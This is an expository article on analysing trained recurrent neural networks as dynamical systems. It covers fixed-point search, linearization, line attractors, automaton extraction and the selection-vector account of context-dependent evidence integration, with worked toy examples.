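# Trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems: trajectories, evidence accumulation and mechanistic explanation

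## Recurrent networks and the language of dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence of items, such as words, sounds or measurements, one at a time and carries a running summary of the sequence from each step to the next. This summary, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers with one entry for each unit in the recurrent layer. RNNs were the usual tool for text until the transformer displaced them. Newer state-space models such as Mamba, described in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), also update a state step by step.

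Training specifies what an RNN should output but not how it should compute it. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) contrasted trained networks with older ones whose designers had built in a known mechanism. A trained network may give the right answers while the activity of its hundreds of units follows patterns that nobody can interpret. They proposed treating such a network as a dynamical system, a state that changes over time according to a fixed rule, and studying it with the existing mathematics for such systems.

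### The update and the readout

At each step t the network combines its previous hidden state h_{t-1} with the current input x_t, a vector that stands for the item it is reading:

h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Training fixes the function F, and the network applies the same F at every step. In the simplest design, F multiplies each vector by a matrix of weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the sum.

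A network with a single unit is enough to show what the update can do. Suppose the input is +1 for a favourable word, −1 for an unfavourable one and 0 for any other, and the rule is h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t. Starting from zero, the inputs +1, 0, +1, −1 give the states 1, 1, 2 and 1, so the state is a running total. If the rule is instead h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + x_t, the same inputs give 1, 0.5, 1.25 and −0.375. Two favourable words and one unfavourable word now give a negative result, because by the end the unit has lost most of the early input. The first rule performs integration, or evidence accumulation, which means adding up the contributions of successive inputs. The second rule is a leaky version of it. Much of the mathematics below measures this leak in networks with hundreds of units.

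When the sequence ends, a linear readout turns the last hidden state h_T into scores, one for each class:

y = W h_T + b

Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, call each row of the matrix W a readout vector. To score a class, the network takes the dot product of the final state and that class's readout vector, and adds a constant. The score therefore rises as the state moves in the direction of the readout vector, and movement at right angles to it doesn't change the score. With two classes, a single readout vector is enough, and the sign of the score determines the predicted class.

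Two widely used designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step and multiplies into parts of its state. A gate near 1 keeps an old value almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 clears it so a new one can replace it. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, and Aitken and colleagues count both as part of its hidden state.

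### States as points, sequences as paths

*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) uses a pendulum to introduce dynamical systems. The pendulum's position and velocity completely describe its state at any moment, so we can plot that state as a point on a graph of one against the other. As the pendulum swings, the point travels round a loop. A tap knocks the point off its loop, and afterwards the pendulum follows its own rule again from wherever the tap has left it.

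The sheet of paper is the pendulum's state space. An RNN's state space has one axis for each hidden unit, so each hidden state of a 256-unit network is a point in a 256-dimensional space. A ten-word sentence moves the network ten steps from its starting point, and the resulting sequence of states is the sentence's trajectory. Each word acts on the network as the finger's tap acts on the pendulum, except that the network receives a new input at every step and so never evolves for long without one.

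Nobody can draw a space with 256 axes, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which a set of points varies most. In a cloud of points shaped like a flattened cigar, the first principal component runs along the length, the second across the width, and the third through the thickness. If the cloud is nearly flat, a plot of the first two components loses little. Researchers report the share of the total variance that the leading components cover, and Aitken and colleagues often take the number of components needed to reach 95% as the number of dimensions that the states effectively occupy.

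A direction with little variance may still matter to the computation, though. Vyas and colleagues recommend using two- or three-dimensional plots only for intuition, and doing quantitative analysis in enough dimensions to cover nearly all the variance. Even a plot that covers most of the variance can miss part of the computation. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that the movements by which a network registers words like "not" lay outside its top two components.

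### Fixed points, stability and attractors

Hold the input constant and there may be states that the update leaves where they are. Such a state h* is a fixed point. It satisfies

h* = F(h*, x*)

where x* is the constant input. What matters next is what happens to a state that starts a little to one side. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, and a fixed point of this sort is stable. A marble balanced on the top of a dome rolls away whichever way it goes, and a fixed point that repels in every direction is a repeller. Between these lies the saddle point, which resembles a mountain pass: a marble on the ridge rolls down towards the pass, but any push to the side sends it into one valley or the other. Sussillo and Barak gave saddles a large role. A saddle with many attracting directions and one repelling direction can gather states from a wide region and then send them on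 to two different destinations, depending on the side from which they leave.

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, to which nearby states return. The region from which they return is its basin of attraction. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor with one point. A line attractor is more like a level gutter, where a marble rolls down from either side to the bottom and stays wherever along the length it arrives. The network corrects disturbances that push its state off the line but not those that move it along the line, so the position along the line can store a continuous quantity such as a running total.

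These landscapes are only pictures. A network's state can also spiral or circle indefinitely, as no marble rolling straight downhill could.

Few trained networks have an exact line of fixed points, and few tasks need one. A state that drifts very little over a thousand steps is effectively fixed when the network reads only fifty words. Researchers call such a state a slow point, or an approximate fixed point. They find both exact and approximate fixed points with a numerical search for states that barely change from one step to the next. Aitken and colleagues, for instance, count a state as fixed if it stays approximately constant for about the length of the task's phrases.

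### Linearization

The function F is nonlinear, and nonlinear systems, unlike linear ones, rarely have solutions that anyone can write down. Linearization approximates F near a chosen state with a linear function, just as a small enough piece of a smooth curve looks almost straight.

Take a fixed point h* and write Δh for the displacement of the state from it, so that h_t = h* + Δh_t. Write the input in the same way, as x* plus a difference Δx_t. To first order,

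h_t ≈ F(h*, x*) + J_rec Δh_{t-1} + J_inp Δx_t

The recurrent Jacobian J_rec is a table of slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which unit i's next value changes for each small change in unit j's present value. The input Jacobian J_inp holds the corresponding slopes for the entries of the input. Since h* is a fixed point, F(h*, x*) equals h*, and subtracting h* from both sides removes it. If x* is zero, Δx_t is simply the input x_t. What remains is

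Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_{t-1} + J_inp x_t

At each step, the recurrent Jacobian J_rec multiplies the existing displacement from the fixed point, and the new input adds J_inp x_t. If the state starts at the fixed point, its displacement is J_inp x_1 after one input and J_rec J_inp x_1 + J_inp x_2 after two. In general, an input x that arrives k steps before the end contributes J_rec^k J_inp x, and the final displacement is the sum of these contributions.

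Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used this result to separate the effect of each word from the effects of all the others. This separation is convenient but limiting, because no input to a single linear system can change the effect of another. Such a system therefore cannot explain how a network handles a phrase like "not good", in which "not" changes the meaning of "good".

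### What the network keeps, and where it keeps it

Powers of a matrix are hard to read directly. Eigenvectors make them easy. A right eigenvector r of J_rec is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, J_rec r = λr, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. A displacement along r stays along r and changes by the factor λ at every step. A direction of this kind, together with its factor, is an eigenmode. Each eigenmode also has a left eigenvector l, which satisfies l J_rec = λl and measures how much of that mode a given displacement contains. If the matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, scaled so that l·r = 1 within each mode, the contribution of an input k steps back becomes

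J_rec^k J_inp x = Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (l_a · J_inp x)

For each mode a, the left eigenvector determines how much of the push enters the mode, the eigenvalue determines how much of that remains after k steps, and the right eigenvector gives the direction of what remains.

If all the eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, every mode shrinks and the fixed point is stable. If some have magnitude above 1 and the rest below, the point is a saddle. Complex eigenvalues make the state spiral toward or away from the fixed point, and |λ| still sets the rate of decay or growth.

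In a symmetric matrix the left and right eigenvectors coincide. The Jacobians of trained networks are seldom symmetric, and a small example shows why the distinction is worth the trouble. Take two units and the recurrent Jacobian

J = [[1, 0.5], [0, 0.5]]

Suppose an input pushes the state by (0, 1), which changes only the second unit. With no further input, the next state is (0.5, 0.5), then (0.75, 0.25), then (0.875, 0.125), and the state approaches (1, 0). The push moves from the second unit to the first, and the two values sum to 1 at every step.

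The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left eigenvector is (1, 1). The dot product of the push (0, 1) with the left eigenvector is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the network stores the push at full strength along the right eigenvector (1, 0). Because the push is at right angles to (1, 0), anyone who looked only at the storage direction would wrongly conclude that the network does not store it.

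A push of (1, −1) has a dot product of zero with (1, 1), and its effect dies away as the state goes to (0.5, −0.5), then (0.25, −0.25), and so on toward zero. After a push of (2, 1), the state ends up at (3, 0). Two pushes of (0, 1) that arrive at different times add up, and the state ends up at (2, 0). The system therefore integrates its input, and its line attractor is the first axis.

To affect the answer, the stored quantity must also lie in a direction that the readout picks up. With the readout vector (1, 0), the push of (0, 1) eventually adds 1 to the score. If the readout vector is (0, 1) instead, the score begins at 1 and fades to 0, even though the network still holds all the evidence.

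### From eigenvalues to time constants

An eigenvalue of 0.99 and one of 0.999 look much alike, and for a memory they are very different. It helps to convert them into steps. A mode that shrinks by the factor |λ| at each step has the size |λ|^t after t steps. Setting this equal to the exponential e^{−t/τ} and solving for τ gives the time constant

τ = 1 / |ln|λ||

which is the number of steps in which a decaying mode falls to about 37% of its size. When the items are words, the time constant is a number of words.

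| Eigenvalue | Time constant, in steps | Share left after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | less than a billionth |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 13% |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 82% |

A mode with an eigenvalue of exactly 1 has an infinite time constant. By the end of a 200-word text, a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 retains almost nothing of the opening sentence, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.999 retains most of it. Whether a mode counts as slow therefore depends on the length of the task.

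### Why the input is usually zero

Each constant input has its own set of fixed points, because changing the input changes where F moves a given state. This is an advantage in some experiments. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* studies networks whose inputs stay constant within each period of a task, so each period can be treated as a separate system.

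A text has no such periods, since every word replaces the one before. The usual solution is to set the input to zero, find the network's fixed points, and then treat each word as a perturbation of the network's behaviour without input. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) describe this procedure in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*. It suits accumulation tasks, where the network must hold a total steady while no relevant input arrives. It might mislead if the zero vector were unlike any input the network receives in practice. Maheswaranathan and colleagues saw no change in their results when they linearized around the average of all word vectors instead, but this check is weaker than it sounds because the average lay within 0.008 of zero.

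When a constant input defines the task, the search for fixed points has to include that input. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, with a constant input specifying which one. The fixed points that accounted for the waves did not exist without that input.

### How far a linearization reaches

A linearization is reliable only near the point where it is computed. Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with three fixed points. Linear approximations describe the motion well near each fixed point but fail in parts of the flow farther away.

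How close the state must be to the chosen point for the linear approximation to hold depends on how sharply F curves. Sussillo and Barak required the linear term to be larger than both the quadratic term, which the approximation drops, and any motion remaining at the point itself. A true fixed point has no remaining motion, so the approximation always holds in some region around it. Around a slow point, the usable region is more like a ring, because the remaining motion dominates very close to the point and the quadratic term dominates far from it. The region can be large. In the sine-wave network, the trajectories went far from the fixed points, but the linear term was still at least twice the size of the quadratic term at all 51 frequencies.

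Near a fixed point, a system behaves in qualitatively the same way as its linearization, provided that no eigenvalue has magnitude 1. This is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues invoke. A perfect line attractor has an eigenvalue of 1, so the theorem gives little assurance for the networks that accumulate evidence best, and the approximation needs checking by measurement. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared a single step of a trained LSTM with the same step computed from the linearization at the nearest fixed point and found an error of around 10%. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the two trajectories diverged. Linearization can therefore explain how a word changes the state at a given place, but one linear system cannot replace the network.

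The expansion can also start from a state other than a fixed point. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also computed the input Jacobian at the state a network had reached just after a particular word, to see how that word changed the network's response to the next one.

### Influential inputs and the process behind an output

Many methods for explaining a network identify the inputs associated with an output. Attribution methods, for example, may score each word by how much the output would change if the word's vector changed slightly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues grant that such methods find the important words, but object that they don't directly show what the network does with them. The two approaches share some mathematics, since Maheswaranathan and Sussillo liken the input Jacobian to attribution and use the recurrent Jacobian to study dynamics. But they answer different questions, as the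 toy networks above show. Give the two-unit network the readout vector (1, 1), and let every favourable word push its state by (0, 1) and every unfavourable word by (0, −1). Its score now equals the running total at every step, like the score of the one-unit counter. Every word of every text has the same influence in both networks, so no method confined to inputs and outputs could tell them apart. Internally, the one-unit network holds the total in place, while the two-unit network passes each new contribution from its second unit to its first. Intervening on the units can test whether an account of this process is a causal explanation or only a good description. Unlike a list of influential words, such an account predicts that setting the second unit to zero straight after a lone favourable word should wipe out the evidence, whereas doing so five steps later should remove about 3% of it.

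## A three-bit memory: finding a network's fixed points

In a network of one or two units, we can find the states where the network comes to rest by hand. With a thousand units we can't, but Sussillo and Barak provided a numerical search that works at that size. They hypothesized that the fixed and slow points near a trained network's usual trajectories, together with the linearized dynamics around them, can reveal how the network does its task. This approach does not require a complete map of the state space. It is easiest to follow in a network so small that the search is unnecessary.

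### A memory with one unit

Take a single unit with the update

h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With the input at zero, a fixed point must satisfy h = tanh(2h). Zero does, and so do about 0.957 and −0.957. The recurrent Jacobian of a single unit is just the slope of its update, which at these points equals 2(1 − h²). At zero the slope is 2, so a small displacement doubles at every step and the point is unstable. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so about five-sixths of any small displacement disappears in one step. The unit therefore has two stable states, enough to store one bit.

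Suppose the unit is at −0.957 and a pulse of x = 2 arrives for one step. The next state is tanh(−1.915 + 2), or 0.085, just above zero. The input then returns to zero and the state climbs through 0.168, 0.324, 0.570, 0.814 and 0.926 to 0.957, so the bit has flipped. A pulse of 1.9 leaves the state at −0.015 instead, and within about ten steps it is back near −0.957. The unstable point at zero is the threshold between the two outcomes, so it is needed to explain the unit's response to a pulse even though the state never settles there.

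These fixed points depend on the input. If it is held at 1 instead of pulsed, the equation becomes h = tanh(2h + 1), whose only solution is about 0.995, so the unit has no memory under that input.

### The search

For a larger network the procedure runs as follows.

1. Freeze the trained weights and choose a constant input x*, which is zero for a task with brief pulses.
2. Run the network on its task, record the states it passes through, and pick some of them as starting points.
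3. From each starting point, adjust the state h, and not the weights, so as to reduce q(h) = ½‖h − F(h, x*)‖².
4. Keep the end points where q is below a tolerance such as 10^-8.
5. Merge duplicates, so that each fixed point counts once.
6. Compute the recurrent Jacobian at each surviving point and use its eigenvalues to classify the point as stable, a saddle or a repeller.

The quantity q is half the squared distance the state would move in one step. Sussillo and Barak wrote their networks in continuous time, where F gives a velocity and q is half the squared speed, which they compare to kinetic energy. The form above is the equivalent for networks that update in steps.

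Running the network until it stops finds attractors, and running the dynamics backward finds repellers. Neither finds saddles, which push states away whichever way time runs. Every fixed point, stable or not, is a minimum of q, because q is zero there and can't be negative. In the one-unit memory, for example, the unit goes to 0.957 when started at 0.2 without input, whereas gradient descent on q from the same starting point goes to the threshold at zero.

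### What the tolerance and the starting states can miss

The tolerance on q limits how fast the network's state can be moving at a point that is accepted as fixed. With q as defined above, a tolerance of 10^-8 allows a movement of about 0.00014 per step, which adds up to at most 0.007 over fifty steps if the speed stays the same. Some papers divide the squared speed by the number of units N instead of by 2. For a network of 256 units, the same tolerance then allows movement eleven times as fast, so identical thresholds in two papers may correspond to different speeds.

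The right tolerance for q depends on how long the task lasts. In the one-unit memory, the negative memory and the threshold approach each other as the constant input rises from zero, and at about 0.533 they merge and vanish. At an input of 0.54, no fixed point remains on the negative side, but near −0.71 the state moves by only 0.0036 per step, and a trajectory that starts at −0.957 needs about forty steps to cross zero. For a task of ten steps, the unit therefore still has two memories. But q at the slowest point is about 6 × 10^-6, so a search with a tolerance of 10^-8 would reject that point.

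Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost of a fixed point. The search finds ghosts because the gradient of q is (J_rec − I)ᵀ(F(h, x*) − h), where I is the identity matrix. This is zero at any fixed point, and also wherever J_rec has an eigenvalue of 1 and the remaining motion lies along the corresponding left eigenvector. Sussillo and Barak expected most local minima in recurrent networks to be of this kind. A ghost can shape the trajectories around it much as a fixed point would, so researchers have to judge from the task, rather than from the optimizer's output, whether to keep it.

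Starting states also limit the search, because minimization only goes downhill from where it begins and q has many valleys. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, compared a baseline solver, which could also end at slow points, with a method that traces a curve through the state space. The curve contains the fixed points, and along it the network's one-step movement stays parallel to one chosen direction. On one network of 64 units, only the tracing method found 694 of the fixed points, only the baseline found another 476, and both lists were far from complete.

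Missing some fixed points may matter little for Sussillo and Barak's purpose, because a fixed point far from every state the network visits may have no bearing on the task. For this reason, they started their searches from states on the network's own trajectories. But a count of a network's fixed points includes only those the search found, and an account built from one set of inputs may fail on inputs that drive the network into new states.

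Computed fixed points carry rounding errors, so deciding when two are the same takes some care. Katz and Reggia treated two points as duplicates if every coordinate differed by less than 2^-21, about half a millionth. The fixed-point finder in the software library canns uses a default uniqueness tolerance of 0.001. A coarse tolerance can merge neighbouring points that are distinct, while a fine one can split a single line of slow points into hundreds of separate points. The canns finder also drops distant outliers by default, and renn, another code library, has a function that removes any point with no other point close by. Either step could discard an isolated saddle.

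### Eight corners and the saddles between them

Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is the three-bit flip-flop. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but at random times carries a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output must take the sign of the latest pulse and hold it until the next one arrives. Each output must ignore pulses on the other two inputs. Since each output is +1 or −1, the network must distinguish 2³ = 8 possible memories.

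Three copies of the one-unit memory side by side would store three bits, given pulses strong enough to flip them. Each copy has three fixed points, so the combined system has 27. Eight of these have every unit at ±0.957 and form the corners of a cube. Twelve have one unit at zero and lie at the midpoints of the cube's edges, each with one unstable direction, along the edge. The six at the centres of the faces each have two unstable directions, and the one at the centre of the cube has three. To flip a bit, a pulse has to push the state from a corner along an edge, past the saddle at the midpoint.

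The network learned this design through training. Sussillo and Barak began with 1,000 randomly connected units and a training rule that changed only the output weights. The outputs fed back into the network, so the rule also changed its dynamics. They collected trajectories covering every transition between memories, picked 600 states from them at random, and ran the search with the input at zero. The search found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory, and in a plot of the first three principal components they sit at the corners of a cube. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The remaining two had four unstable directions each, which seemed to connect three memories and served no obvious purpose.

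The trained network only approximates the ideal cube. Each of a cube's twelve edges joins a different pair of corners, but some pairs of memories in the network had more than one saddle between them. Networks that people design to store eight patterns don't have these extra saddles.

A saddle can lie between two memories without the network using it, so Sussillo and Barak tested the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the pulse size in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulses grew, the state came closer to the saddle before falling back, until a large enough pulse carried it over to the new memory. The one-unit memory responds to pulses of 1.9 and 2 in the same way. The experiment is good evidence that the saddle marks the threshold, but it covered only one of the 24 single-bit transitions and changed the input rather than the saddle itself.

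The plot also needed different axes for this test. The pulses push the state in directions outside the first three principal components, so a picture of the cube alone shows where the network stores its bits but not how a pulse writes a new one.

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, found a more regular version of the cube, with eight stable points and saddles that had one, two or three unstable directions. They also made a graph of how the fixed points connect by starting the network a small distance from each one, 100 times, and recording where it ended up. A stable point leads only back to itself, and every unstable point leads to two or more nearby stable ones. The network therefore can't leave a memory without a pulse. Once a pulse has moved the state near a saddle, the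 saddle's unstable directions determine where it can go next. This is the standard account of the flip-flop, although some trained networks do the task without fixed points.

### A sine wave and a moving average

The flip-flop is an easy test for fixed-point analysis because the network's task is to hold a state. The 200-unit sine-wave generator from the previous section is a harder one. For each of its 51 frequencies, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the network's state follows. (The four slowest waves had a second one outside the loop.) Every central point had two unstable directions, along which the linearized state spiraled outward. The linear system's rotation speed, given by the imaginary part of its eigenvalues, closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases, so the dynamics around a point the network never visits accounted for the timing of its output.

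In the third task the input pulses could take any value between −1 and 1, and a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two, so it had to store two continuous quantities. Training produced a plane of slow points, where a designer might have built a plane of fixed points with one axis for the latest pulse and the other for the one before. At these slow points two modes barely decayed and the other 98 decayed quickly, so the state fell rapidly onto the plane and then stayed almost where it landed. Sussillo and Barak also found two fixed points on the plane, but their influence showed only when the network ran for 1,000 seconds, and a normal trial took about 30. A search restricted to true fixed points would have returned only these two and missed the slow points that stored the pulse values.

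They also tested how well the linearizations at the slow points explained the network's behavior. At each moment they replaced the network with the linear system at the nearest of 2,000 slow points, and compared the behavior of the two after a pulse. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for moving the previous value into the older slot. Pulses drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 have a variance of 0.33, so the linear approximation is good for the first operation and noticeably rougher for the second.

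Sussillo and Barak also damaged the network by adding random noise to its recurrent weights. The plane stayed roughly in place, but q rose at all its slow points and the output began to drift. We would expect this if the slowness of those points preserves the memory.

### An older practice: extracting an automaton

The flip-flop's eight memories and the transitions between them form a finite-state machine, and researchers had been extracting such machines from recurrent networks for two decades before Sussillo and Barak's paper. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural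 Networks*, recovered complete automata from networks that had learned to classify strings of 0s and 1s. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count this work as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability and liken it to the search for circuits in language models.

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) noticed that a trained network's hidden states tend to form clusters, and supposed that each group of clusters stands for one state of an automaton. They cut each unit's range into a few equal intervals, which divides the state space into cells. Starting from the initial state, they fed in each symbol and noted which cell the network landed in. If the cell was new, they added a state to the automaton; otherwise they added only a transition. They repeated this until no new cells appeared, then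 used a standard algorithm to merge states that could be combined without changing which strings the automaton accepts.

It worked well on small grammars. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues had a program generate a ten-state automaton. They trained networks on 1,000 of its strings without looking at the automaton, then recovered it exactly from the networks. The networks made a few errors on strings of up to 15 symbols, but the extracted automaton made none on strings of any length.

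To measure this gap, Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on each of five training sets drawn from another random ten-state automaton. They extracted several automata from each network by varying the number of intervals. The table gives average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols, counting only automata that classified the whole training set correctly.

| Training strings | Network | Smallest automaton | Other automata |
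|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The smallest automaton is the obvious choice for recovering the grammar, and Omlin and Giles recommend it. It can't be a faithful description of the network, though, because it is almost always right and the network gets one long string in twenty wrong. Omlin and Giles attribute the network's errors to internal states that become unstable as strings get longer, and the automaton leaves out this drift. With 300 or more training strings, the larger automata made errors about as often as the networks did. They may be closer to what the networks do, though matching error rates don't show that they fail on the same strings.

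Dividing the states into cells causes a more basic problem. Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that when a network is sensitive to initial conditions, measuring its state coarsely can make extraction return illusory finite-state descriptions. For example, if the range of the one-unit memory is divided into three equal intervals, the states −0.015 and 0.085 fall into the same cell, although without further input the first ends at −0.957 and the second at 0.957. Some networks also have no equivalent finite automaton to extract, because, as Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, networks of this type can learn languages that no finite automaton recognizes.

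Later methods have improved on the cells. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extracted faithful automata from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of small test grammars. But an automaton still needs a fixed alphabet of inputs. It can specify that a pulse of +1 flips a bit, but it has no entry for a pulse of 0.6. The fixed points and their saddles explain why the memories last and how strong a pulse must be to change one. But they don't provide the automaton's overview, because each linearization describes only its own neighbourhood.

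### Shrinking a network around its fixed points

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, combine the two approaches in a type of network where neither cells nor a numerical search is needed. All its units are linear except for a few chosen ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLU units defines a region of the state space, and inside each region the update is exactly linear plus a constant. The fixed points can therefore be found without choosing a tolerance or a starting state, by solving a set of linear equations for each region and checking whether the solution lies inside it.

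Except in degenerate cases, these equations have a single solution, so each region holds at most one fixed point. To reproduce Q fixed points, a network therefore needs at least Q regions. P ReLU units give at most 2^P regions, so the network needs at least log₂ Q units, rounded up. For the 27 fixed points of the ideal three-bit cube, it needs at least five units.

A network near this minimum is much easier to interpret but hard to train directly. Tamura and Tanaka instead trained networks with ten ReLU units and then reduced them. They drew the graph of regions that each network visited and turned its ReLU units into linear ones, one by one. Each change removes a boundary and merges the regions on either side. They ruled out any merger that would put two fixed points into one region. They then retrained the remaining networks, starting from the large network's weights and using its behaviour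 as a guide.

On the three-bit flip-flop with six ReLU units, this produced a minimal working network in about 78% of cases, compared with 29% for direct training. For two bits and four ReLU units, the rates were 92% and 48%. The gain was much smaller on the hardest reconstruction tasks, such as a Chua system with nine fixed points, where success rose from about 3% to 8%. The number of fixed points is only a lower limit on the number of regions a network needs, because the network may also need regions without a fixed point to carry the state from one place to another.

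Tamura and Tanaka compared the successful reduced flip-flop networks with the ideal grid, counting a point as recovered only if it had the right position and stability. All the memory corners were recovered. The reduced networks had about 41% of the ideal three-bit saddles, compared with 28% for the large networks they were derived from and 24% for the directly trained ones. A flip-flop evidently needs its eight corners, but training can arrange the routes between them in many ways.

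## Choosing which evidence to count: context-dependent integration

Some decisions require integrating only the relevant part of the evidence. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, studied this problem in two macaque monkeys, A and F. On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of moving red and green dots and had to judge either their main direction of motion or their main colour, as indicated by the shape and colour of the fixation point. It answered by looking at one of two targets, and the same dots could require opposite answers depending on which feature it had to judge. Over more than 280,000 trials, both monkeys based their choices mostly on the relevant evidence.

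### The irrelevant evidence still arrives

During the task, Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which combines the activity of several neighbouring cells. They recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. Most recordings came from separate sessions, so they averaged each unit's activity over trials of the same kind and combined the averages into a single population state.

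Individual units responded to a mixture of choice, motion, colour and context. To separate these influences, the researchers used targeted dimensionality reduction. They kept the first 12 principal components of the population's activity and used linear regression to find four perpendicular axes within them, one for each variable. The resulting trajectories were reliable, as responses in one randomly chosen set of trials explained 94% of the variance in the remaining trials.

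During a trial, the state moved gradually along the choice axis, as an integrator's state would. It also swung out along the motion and colour axes, farther when the evidence was stronger, even if that evidence was irrelevant. Strong motion on a colour trial moved the state farther along the motion axis than medium motion on a motion trial, but only the medium motion had much effect on the monkey's choice.

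Signals for irrelevant evidence in prefrontal cortex are hard to reconcile with the usual explanation, that the brain filters out such evidence before it gets there. Mante and colleagues also considered two mechanisms within prefrontal cortex. Context might rotate the motion input so that it points along the choice axis only when motion matters, or it might rotate the choice axis instead. But the axes pointed in nearly the same directions in both contexts. In monkey F, however, the pattern of activity for colour closely resembled the pattern for choice, as early filtering would predict, so the case against filtering rests on motion in both monkeys and colour in only one. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, used a different method to find the axes and also reported signals for both relevant and irrelevant evidence.

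### Two lines and a selection vector

Mante and colleagues then trained an RNN on an equivalent task. The network received a noisy motion input, a noisy colour input and a constant signal indicating the context, and its output had to end at +1 or −1 according to the relevant input. Training did not specify how the network should discount the irrelevant input.

A fixed-point search with the sensory inputs off and the context signal on found an approximate line attractor in each context. Each line has a stable fixed point at either end, one for each choice. The two lines lie in different parts of the state space and never exist at the same time, because each depends on its own context signal.

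To find out why only relevant evidence moves the state along the line, the researchers started the network at its fixed points and applied one-millisecond pulses. A motion pulse initially moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state settled back onto the line, it travelled farther in the direction of the pulse in the motion context, but returned to roughly where it had started in the colour context.

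The left eigenvector of the slow mode, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, explains this. As in the two-unit integrator from the first section, the lasting effect of a pulse is its dot product with this vector, however far the pulse initially moves the state along the line. That integrator, with Jacobian rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) and selection vector (1, 1), can represent the network in the motion context. For the colour context, the sign of the connection from the second unit to the first is reversed, so the rows are (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.5). This leaves the line attractor in place but changes the selection vector to (1, −1).

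Now suppose that in both contexts a motion pulse pushes the state by (1, 1) and a colour pulse pushes it by (1, −1).

| | Motion pulse (1, 1) | Colour pulse (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the line at first, either context | 1 | 1 |
| Lasting movement, motion context | 2 | 0 |
| Lasting movement, colour context | 0 | 2 |

In the motion context, a motion pulse moves the state through (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (1.75, 0.25) toward (2, 0). In the colour context, the same pulse moves the state through (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 0).

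The example also shows how irrelevant evidence can be prominent in a recording without affecting the total. If a colour pulse arrives at every step in the motion context, the state settles at (2, −2), well away from the line. When the pulses stop, it returns to (0, 0).

A network with fixed weights can change its Jacobian in this way because a unit's influence depends on the slope of its nonlinear function. The context signal moves units to steeper or flatter parts of this function, which strengthens some pathways and weakens others. In the trained network, the selection vector at fixed points all along each line was aligned with the relevant input and orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

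### Comparing the network with the recordings

The network's trajectories shared the main features of the monkeys' trajectories: gradual movement along a choice axis, excursions that grew with the strength of the evidence, axes that kept their directions, and a separate region for each context. One clear difference was that the monkeys' excursions faded before the dots disappeared, whereas the network's lasted as long as the input. Mante and colleagues suggest that this happened because sensory input to prefrontal cortex weakens after the monkey has decided.

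They also trained two variants of the network. One included an urgency signal that pushed it toward a decision, and it developed a curve of slow points that drifted toward a single stable point. The other was trained only on strong, noiseless evidence and developed a saddle instead of the line. Both variants still used a selection vector that changed direction with context, so selecting evidence this way doesn't require a perfect integrator.

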